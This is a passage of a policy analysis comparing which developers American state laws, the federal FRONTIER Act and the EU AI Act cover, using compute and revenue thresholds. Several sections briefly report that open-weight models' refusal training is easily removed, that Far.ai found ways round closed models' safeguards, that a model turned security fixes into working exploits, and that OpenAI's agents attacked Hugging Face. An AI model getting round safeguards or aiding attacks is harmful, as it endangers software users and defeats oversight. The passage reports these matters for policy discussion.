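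The revenue threshold also determines who can be punished, because all three states reserve their civil penalties for large frontier developers. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, and in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a serious incident would break the law but would not face these penalties, so smaller developers' compliance depends largely on goodwill.

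The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) narrows its coverage in two further ways. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which is a weak limit for a model on the internet. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

The EU's lower level starts at 10²³ FLOP, far below any American threshold and a thousandth of California's. Developers of models at that level only have to document the model and have a copyright policy. The duties about catastrophic risk begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Every model on Epoch AI's list of about eighteen would be in the EU's upper level. CSIS estimated that California's upper tier would cover only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, but that estimate is surely too low, given what outsiders can't see.

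The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, starts from the same threshold as the three state laws, 10²⁶ FLOP. An earlier draft, published in June as the Great American AI Act, was broadly similar in scope to those laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The July bill has three tiers and its own financial tests, which count money over three years so that one good or bad year makes less difference. A court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million a day on any frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, that broke the transparency and reporting rules. The bill's emergency powers would also apply to every tier.

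The bill would also block the corresponding state rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would block. For most developers, the federal duties would be at least as heavy as the state ones. But if the car maker from the earlier example had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, it would drop from the upper tier of the state laws to the lowest federal tier and would no longer need a safety framework.

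*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, by 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

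### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for dropping model thresholds. They would have the law identify companies by the scale of their AI work, for instance by their total spending on research and development. The duties would apply to the company's conduct rather than to one model at a time.

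Part of the argument for using a company's budget instead of training compute is that compute has always been a rough guide to a model's danger and is becoming less reliable. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from reasoning for longer before they answer. A threshold based on the size of a training run may therefore miss a dangerous model and cover a harmless one. A company's budget is also an imprecise measure of danger, but a new training method is less likely to make it suddenly useless.

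Many of the risks also come from the company as a whole. Thieves may steal its model weights, its researchers may use an unreleased model to design the next one, or its managers may ignore a warning from their own staff. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain size is an awkward way to deal with these risks. Bank supervisors, by comparison, look at how a large bank manages its risks overall instead of waiting for a single loan to become alarming.

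Under a company test, duties could also apply to a developer's safety practices as a whole, so fewer of them would depend on when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers now update their models constantly, but the state laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" version without defining the phrase. The FRONTIER Act gives an official 180 days to write criteria for it.

A company test may miss a small company that builds something dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged this in S.B. 53, whose findings state that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Supporters of a company test can reply that frontier models still cost a great deal to build, so the dangerous developers will mostly be rich ones. R1 weakened that reply, and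 distillation weakens it further.

A test based only on spending would also cover firms that spend billions on self-driving cars or on choosing which advertisements to show, though neither kind of AI is likely to help anyone make a nerve agent. To exclude such firms, the law still has to include some description of the models it covers.

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count the combined revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid coverage just by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But an investor that pays for most of a laboratory's work without controlling it is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count.

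Good drafting can't ensure that someone monitors open-weight models. A company's duties end when it shrinks below the threshold or goes bankrupt, but copies of its model remain in circulation, and nobody has a duty to watch what they do.

American lawmakers have in effect followed half of Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice. A developer still has to train a very large model before any duty applies, but the heaviest duties also depend on the company's finances and cover its internal practices as well as its products. This seems a sensible compromise for large companies. It does nothing about a small company with a dangerous model, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both the size and financial tests, and such a company may meet neither.

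### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, since computation gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* reports a forecast that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. The number of developers will be smaller, because the large companies each train several models. The forecast implies that 10²⁶ FLOP will stop distinguishing the most advanced models of the day, and that it will mostly be the financial tests that limit the heavy duties to a few companies.

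Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. If models become dangerous at roughly 10²⁶ operations, the rule should stay even if it covers 200 models. If the aim is to regulate only the leaders, the threshold has to rise as they use more computation. A law could do this automatically by covering, say, every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far. Such a rule would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, but it would stop covering older models even though their abilities hadn't changed. Developers would also need to know how much computation their rivals had used, which is often secret.

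Meanwhile, the computation needed for any given ability is falling as training methods improve, which is a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. If a new method made models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous, the official could publish that finding but would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

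California's review can only recommend changes, in either direction. The Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026 and must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve", which somewhat overstates its flexibility, since each change needs a new act of the legislature. New York and Illinois ask the offices that administer their laws to recommend updates, starting in 2028 and 2029. Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review its criteria at least once a year.

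### Four invented developers

Suppose there are four developers. The first, a foreign laboratory, trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. It earns $200 million a year, only $10 million of it in the United States. The second, an American start-up, downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of legal documents. By the formula, the fine-tuning takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of the computation used in the original training. The third, a mid-sized laboratory, uses far more computation than the foreign one but produces a mediocre model. The fourth is a very large company that leads the field.

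The table assumes that each company's revenue and spending have been steady for three years. The last row is a pure company test, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized laboratory | Giant | Foreign open-weight laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10²¹, added to a base of 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
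| Revenue a year | $5 million | $150 million | $80 billion, half of it from AI | $200 million |
| AI research spending a year | $10 million | $600 million | $20 billion | $400 million |
| High enough benchmark scores? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **California, New York, Illinois** | Not covered | Lower tier | Upper tier | Not covered |
| **EU AI Act** | Light transparency duties at most | Upper level | Upper level | Upper level, if it offers the model in the EU |
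| **FRONTIER Act** | Not covered | Large | Very large | Not covered |
| **Anthropic's framework** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Hassabis's plan** | Probably covered | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| **Company test alone** | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The choice of rule for deciding which developers a law covers matters a great deal to smaller developers but not to the largest ones, which have been asking for regulation and are covered under every rule.

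The compute tests disadvantage the mid-sized laboratory most. Its model is unimpressive, yet the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework and pay for an audit every year because it has spent $1.8 billion on AI over three years. Anthropic's framework has a compute threshold ten times lower but would not cover the laboratory, because the laboratory's revenue and spending are both too low.

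The foreign laboratory has the more capable model but no duties under any American law or bill in the table. It is exempt because it trained efficiently. Its small American revenue is irrelevant, since none of the financial tests considers where the money comes from. If it trained its next model on three times as much data, it would use 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP and enter the lower tier in California. Under the FRONTIER Act it would go straight to the middle tier, with $600 million of revenue and $1.2 billion of spending over three years. Even then, collecting a fine from a company with no American office could be difficult.

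The start-up's position is the least certain. Hassabis would exempt start-ups, but only for their non-frontier models, and a lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier-class model will probably still be frontier-class. He doesn't discuss this case. Taken literally, his plan could require every small company that adapts such a model to submit its own version for testing.

The American compute tests would raise a similar problem if the base model had crossed 10²⁶. All of them count the original training run together with later fine-tuning. California and New York also require the developer itself to have used that much computation, so they wouldn't cover the start-up. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the FRONTIER Act lack that wording, so one could argue that the start-up has trained a frontier model by adding a seven-thousandth to the computation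 used for someone else's. A court would probably reject the argument, but the start-up would still have to pay for legal advice.

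## Why regulate only the developers of the most advanced models?

The American frontier laws place no duties on most AI developers, as the laws' supporters intended. These supporters give four main reasons: danger, cost, the shortage of expert regulators, and competition. People tend to offer the reasons together, but they can support different rules. For example, a law meant to reduce danger should cover a poor company that has built something dangerous, but a law meant to spare small firms expense might exempt it.

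California's S.B. 53 is already in force, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state still faces in implementing it.

### New dangers appear first in the most expensive models

Amodei and Anthropic's main argument is that new dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models, and that only a few companies can afford to train those models. If both claims are true, a law that covers those few companies will reach each new danger when it first appears. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also favour covering only large developers, count five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

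Amodei calls Claude Mythos Preview the "most emblematic example". According to CSIS, it could reportedly find software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Anthropic knew about this ability while it could still decide who got the model, and it restricted the release. A legal duty to test would have applied then, when it could do the most good. Amodei runs the company that built Mythos and wants a law, so his word alone should not settle how dangerous the model was. But an administration opposed to AI regulation took the model seriously enough to restrict access to it.

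Mythos supports the claim that dangerous abilities appear first in leading models, but it doesn't show how long they remain limited to those models. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek's much cheaper R1, which used the same approach, followed about four months later. If dangerous abilities spread that quickly, a law covering only the leading developers would provide a few months' warning, which is useful if someone spends that time on defenses such as repairing vulnerable software.

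The usual objection is that size is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, was almost certainly below that threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that a test based on compute costs could catch harmless systems and overlook risky small ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Anthropic conceded when it endorsed S.B. 53 that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models.

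These examples weaken the case for measuring models more than the case for covering large companies. OpenAI built o1-mini, and any sensible budget threshold would cover OpenAI. A stronger argument against covering only large companies would be a small laboratory that developed a dangerous ability before the leaders did. R1 doesn't show this, because it followed o1, but it makes the possibility easier to imagine.

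### Compliance costs weigh most on small companies

Some costs of obeying a law, such as paying a lawyer to read it, are much the same for every company. They take a larger share of a small firm's income, so a law that covers everyone handicaps small firms against large ones. David Sacks used this argument on 30 November against a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, adds that small developers can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers (a16z, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on making developers argue formally that their models are safe enough, concludes that large developers can absorb the expense.

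Good figures on compliance costs are scarce, and most concern other kinds of law. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, puts the cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, describes the state's official estimates for two sets of privacy rules. A risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768, and changes to automated decision systems would cost between $21,874 and $32,810. These rules apply to companies that handle personal data, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

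A reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden is closer to the present laws. Developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters would have reported to the department every quarter. Officials expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups said this estimate was far too low. Peko Wan suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but Wan's company helps shops accept cryptocurrency and is not a frontier laboratory.

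Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer facing this rule. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He concludes that official figures tend to be too low, but one of the three estimates was lower than the official one, and chatbots have no experience of complying with rules. Official figures are unreliable and can be too low or too high. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork in 2018. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

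The table shows how different costs would affect two companies. The first row multiplies the official figure of 333 hours by $100.61, the hourly rate California's economists used for lawyers. The $5 million in the last row is an invented figure for a heavier law that requires testing and audits.

| Yearly cost of compliance | Share of $20 million in revenue | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
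| $33,500 (official hours for the reporting rule) | 0.17% | 0.007% |
| $815,500 (Wan's highest figure) | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| $5 million (illustration) | 25% | 1% |

Relative to revenue, the burden on the smaller company is always 25 times as large, but this matters only if the cost is large. For a company with $20 million in revenue, a reporting duty that costs $33,500 is a nuisance, but a law that costs $5 million could put it out of business.

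But a company that small is unlikely to train a model above the American thresholds. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier version of California's bill, cites estimates that a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. A company that can spend $80 million on a training run can probably spend another $5 million, or about 6% more. The cost argument is therefore a good reason to have some threshold, but a weaker reason to add a revenue test to a compute threshold that already excludes almost everyone.

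This argument is more persuasive against laws with no such threshold. California's A.B. 1018, a bill on automated decisions, had definitions so broad that the State Water Board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* estimates the cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Those figures also come from chatbots, so the bill's breadth is better evidence of the problem than the estimated cost.

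Some costs also depend on a company's size. A company with one model has less to test than a company with twenty, and an auditor can inspect a small office faster. Legislators can also write lighter duties for small companies, as the state laws do for frontier developers with less revenue. And a precaution can be necessary even if it is expensive. A small airline pays more per passenger to maintain its engines than a large one does, but that is no reason to exempt it from maintenance.

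Wasted effort may be a bigger burden than money. Amodei says that under Anthropic's safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the company's compliance effort. Small companies are least able to absorb such waste, but it is mainly an argument for better rules, for large companies as well as small ones.

### Regulators have few experts

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and AI companies pay them very well. Government experts who review harmless models have less time for dangerous ones, so if most of the risk comes from a few developers, the experts should focus on those. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even unlimited money wouldn't solve the problem soon, because legislators and regulators would still lack time and technical competence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* similarly argues that a regulator with few developers to oversee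 would review them more promptly and thoroughly.

Suppose an agency has 60 evaluators who work in teams of six. If the law covers ten developers and each releases four models a year, a team can spend three months on every model. If it covers 200 developers who release models at the same rate, a team has four or five days for each model. That might be enough time to run a standard set of questions, but probably not to find out whether a determined user could get round the model's safeguards.

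This is a strong argument against compulsory government testing for everyone, but a much weaker one against broad disclosure. An agency can receive incident reports from 200 companies and investigate only the alarming ones, much as a tax authority collects returns from everybody and audits a small fraction. The reports might also help the agency decide which developers its experts should examine.

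A narrow law also takes up experts' time, because somebody has to check who falls outside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to investigate how laboratories train their models if the laboratories have an incentive to stay just under a compute threshold. An expert could spend a month reconstructing a training run without making anyone safer. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a company test.

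The shortage also depends partly on policy. OpenAI wants Congress to let CAISI hire quickly and pay competitive salaries, using special authority like that the government had when it set up its semiconductor subsidy programme. Researchers from industry could serve in government for a few years and then return. If this worked, the agency could cover more developers later, so a shortage of experts in 2026 is a reason to start with a few companies, not to exempt the others permanently.

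The argument also depends on the assumption that the risk is concentrated in a few developers. If a small laboratory built a dangerous model, a regulator that had assigned all its experts to the large developers might not find out until the model had done harm.

### Exemptions protect competition and research

The companies that would be covered make this argument themselves. OpenAI says that a federal law should avoid needless barriers for start-ups and researchers and should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt start-ups and very small companies based on their revenue or research spending. Hassabis's proposed exemption for non-frontier models would serve the same purpose.

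They argue that new entrants keep prices down and try ideas the leaders have neglected, while universities and open-source projects publish work that others can check. Legal duties discourage all of them, so exempting them keeps the market open and research going. Legal duties are especially hard on open-source projects, since a group of volunteers may have no revenue, no lawyer and no control over where people use its software.

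No one seems to have measured how many AI start-ups a frontier law would deter. The American laws provide little evidence so far because they exempt nearly all start-ups. Exempt companies may still be affected. For instance, a bank that buys software from a start-up could insist on the same safety documents it gets from a large supplier.

Start-ups, universities and open-source projects also differ greatly from one another. A start-up may have raised billions of dollars, and a model is no safer because it came from a university. An open-source project may come from three students or from one of the world's largest companies. Hassabis's plan handles this better than a blanket exemption would, because coverage would depend only on what a model can do. He would also give open-source representatives seats on the board of his standards body.

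More competition may not make AI safer, either. Hassabis himself says developers are caught in an "extremely intense" race in which progress outpaces understanding. Each new company near the front gives the others another reason to hurry. Competition could still lower prices and keep a few firms from controlling the technology, but those benefits have to be weighed against the risks of a faster race.

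### Companies may stop just below the line

All four arguments lead to a threshold, which gives companies a reason to stay under it. The best-known evidence comes from French labour law. Only employers with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information about every employee.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found far fewer manufacturing firms with exactly 50 employees than with 49. Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, *Why small isn't always beautiful*, shows a drop at 50 employees in France but not in the United States.

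The number of firms normally declines with size according to a power law. Garicano and colleagues measured how far France departs from this pattern, with more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer at every size above. From this they calculated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lose most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and escape the duties. The bunching at 49 is clear in the raw data, but the GDP figures depend on an economic model and deserve less confidence.

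AI companies probably have less reason than French employers to stop growing. Most of the French cost rises with each worker, so it keeps weighing on a firm as it expands. The cost of writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor rises much more slowly than revenue. Suppose a company would face a yearly compliance cost C once its revenue passed a threshold T, and it keeps a share m of each extra dollar as profit. If it would otherwise earn revenue R, it gains by stopping at the threshold only when the profit it gives up is smaller than the cost:

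m × (R − T) < C

If the threshold is $500 million, the cost is $5 million and the company keeps 20% of each extra dollar as profit, stopping growth at the threshold saves money only if revenue would otherwise have been less than $525 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year grows from $500 million to $525 million in about 26 days. If it kept only 2% of each extra dollar, that limit would rise to $750 million, but investors in young AI companies mostly pay for growth and would be unlikely to want managers to stop it.

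A compute threshold is much easier to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, about 6% less, and its model would probably be almost as good. Developers could also dispute what counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether it should count the computation that produced artificial training data. If the leaders' models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, as Sacks says, they would have to give up nine tenths of their computation to stay under 10²⁶, so the temptation is greatest for companies a little behind them.

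Splitting a company in two is a less promising way to avoid coverage. Affiliates' revenue counts together, so the owners would have to give up control of one half, and few developers would give up their best model to avoid paying for an audit.

Honest companies that grow past the line have a different problem, because their duties increase all at once. A frontier developer in Illinois that earns $499 million one year and $501 million the next moves from the lower tier's duties to the upper tier's. France's experience suggests that smaller steps would cause less trouble. It has other thresholds at 10 and 20 employees, but Garicano and colleagues found that the one at 50 was by far the most important.

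The FRONTIER Act's three tiers and three-year totals make each step smaller and easier to foresee. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would also cover a company that plans to spend more than $1 billion on AI research in the current year, so its duties could begin before it had spent the money. A law could instead give a company two years after crossing the threshold to take on the full duties. That would be easier on a growing business, but the company could train several new models in that time.

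## Why cover every developer?

California Governor Gavin Newsom made the best-known argument against narrow coverage when he vetoed S.B. 1047 on 29 September 2024, though he later signed a narrow law. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophe and created a state board to oversee them. Newsom (2024) warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

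He also complained that the bill did not account for where a system was used. It set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. His two objections lead to different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover dangerous models whoever builds them. But if the danger depends on the setting, the law could regulate the bank or hospital that uses the model instead of the model itself.

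Exactly a year later, Newsom signed S.B. 53 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He accepted the narrow scope he had criticised in return for much lighter duties for developers.

California has since passed many laws in line with his other objection. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports two on AI auditors, signed on 9 September 2026. A law on companion chatbots, signed the next day, requires independent child-safety audits and lets harmed children sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). On 30 September Newsom signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline people. These laws apply to employers and chatbot operators regardless of the size of the model they use. California still has no law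 aimed at small developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

### How quickly abilities spread

Narrow coverage works best if dangerous abilities stay with the leading developers for a long time. Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, have both measured how long other models take to catch up.

| Models compared with the best closed models | Measured by | Date | Lag |
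|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, cyberattack skills | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyberattack skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming chip, general ability | Epoch AI | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

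The gaming chip in the last row costs less than $2,500. Anyone who can afford one can run a model at home that does about as well on the benchmarks as the best model in the world did a year earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most detail on a dangerous skill. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. Epoch's later figure is slightly longer, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't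 show that the lag has grown again.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching for an intruder, which makes them easier to attack than a real company's. But open-weight models can also attack real software. Epoch's list of findings on *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

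Other evidence suggests that the gap is wider than the table shows. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark, but not on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the real gap is almost twice what the public ones show, so a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly finds closed models more robust than open ones with the same scores.

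A longer lag strengthens the case for narrow coverage because it gives defenders more warning. A software company can repair most of a list of vulnerabilities in eight months but would struggle to do so in four, and a hospital with old equipment might struggle even in eight. Neither lag is long enough to develop a new vaccine and distribute it widely.

A bigger problem for existing laws is that these models need so little computation. Epoch AI estimates that eight recent open-weight models, from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and OpenAI, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below both the EU's upper threshold and the American one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's combined index as xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 86 times as much computation. Epoch calls its figure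 for Grok speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a law based on a compute threshold would treat two equally capable models very differently. The newest open-weight models may be larger.

### Why later models cost less

A developer that is behind another can save money through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. The model can then learn how to solve hard problems from those answers instead of by trial and error. Most closed developers forbid this in their terms of use, but any customer can collect answers, and questions asked for distillation can look much like other customers' questions.

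Epoch AI's figures show how much a small model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with about 32 billion parameters, answered 47% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science problems. Four months later DeepSeek published a version of the same size that it had trained on R1's answers, and it scored 62%. By May 2025 a model trained this way with only 8 billion parameters scored 61%, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from the previous September. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so they may be further behind at other work than their scores suggest.

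Distillation can cost almost nothing. A team from Stanford and other institutions trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems that a Google model had worked through. The resulting model, s1, scored nearly 60% on the same test. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which costs about $14 at $2 per chip per hour.

Better training methods also reduce costs for everyone, including developers who don't copy others. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of ten in 27 months, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in early 2029.

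Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the Firefox attacks followed the same trend, one that costs $1,000 now would cost $100 to $200 in a year. Defence also gets cheaper, but an attacker needs only one vulnerability that the defender has missed.

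### Safeguards on open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what people ask, watch for suspicious patterns and ban customers. Once the weights are public, only the refusal training still applies to every copy, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

Some developers' models refuse few dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. A regulator that examined only the most capable model would have examined Claude and not GLM-5.2, which was more likely to help an attacker.

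Safeguards on closed models fail too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get round them in models from xAI and Google. Those companies could at least fix the problem, whereas Z.ai can protect only the copy on its own servers.

Open weights also have benefits that a law covering every developer could reduce. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model later. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The model will handle attack code, which worries SaferAI but presumably helped the defenders.

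### Specialised biological models

Newsom's phrase "smaller, specialized models" fits biology better than any other field. Some scientific models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and they can be powerful at a size that no frontier law covers. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute published in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), which is roughly a forty-fifth of the American threshold. Scientists have used related models to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which may one day help doctors treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

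Arc left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. No law required this, and another laboratory could decide differently. The California, New York and Illinois laws wouldn't apply even to a far larger biological model, because they cover only general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered biological models better, setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

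In 2022 scientists at a small American drug company reported that their model, built to find medicines, had listed 40,000 probably toxic molecules in under six hours when they set it to look for harmful ones. Some were known nerve agents. The scientists made none of them, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. Specialised models mostly help people who already have laboratory skills, while a general chatbot may also help a beginner through the practical steps. A country could therefore face more risk from the chatbot even if the specialised model contains more knowledge of biology.

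Covering the developers of such models is one way to reduce the danger. California has chosen another, listed in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which will require companies that make synthetic genes to verify who their customers are and check what they are ordering. The rule applies when a design on a computer becomes physical material, so it works whether the design came from a large company's model, a student's model or no model at all. It does not address orders placed with careless suppliers abroad.

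### Harm from ordinary products

Another argument for broad coverage is that most people harmed by AI today are harmed by ordinary products, such as a hiring tool that rejects them unfairly or a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm. The size of the model hardly matters in these cases. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring program that was tiny by today's standards. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

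Several governments have rules for such systems that depend on their use, or on whether the public can use them.

| Rule | What brings a company under it | Exemption for small companies | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | AI used in listed fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing, or for safety in regulated products | None, though paperwork is simpler | Risk management, records, human oversight, assessment before sale | December 2027; August 2028 for regulated products |
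| China's generative AI measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | None | Rules on content and data; for services that could sway public opinion, a security assessment and filing | August 2023 |
| Colorado's automated decisions law | AI that materially influences decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters | None | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | January 2027 |
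| California's automated decisions rules | AI that replaces human judgment in similar decisions | Below about $28 million in revenue, unless the company handles or sells a lot of personal data | Notice, access to information, a way to opt out or appeal | January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk rules are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. A five-person start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants has to comply with the high-risk rules, even if it bought the underlying model from someone else. Most of the duties under those rules were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the AI Act that year and postponed them by at least 16 months.

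Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 act would have made companies take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the legislature replaced the act in May, before it took effect. Under the new version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a developer must tell its customers what its system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. A lender that uses the system to turn down an applicant must explain the system's part in the decision within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

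PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. The change also substantially weakens Colorado's act, because a company that discovers its system disadvantages a group of applicants now has no duty under the act to prevent it, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The act's scope remains broad, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that it applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

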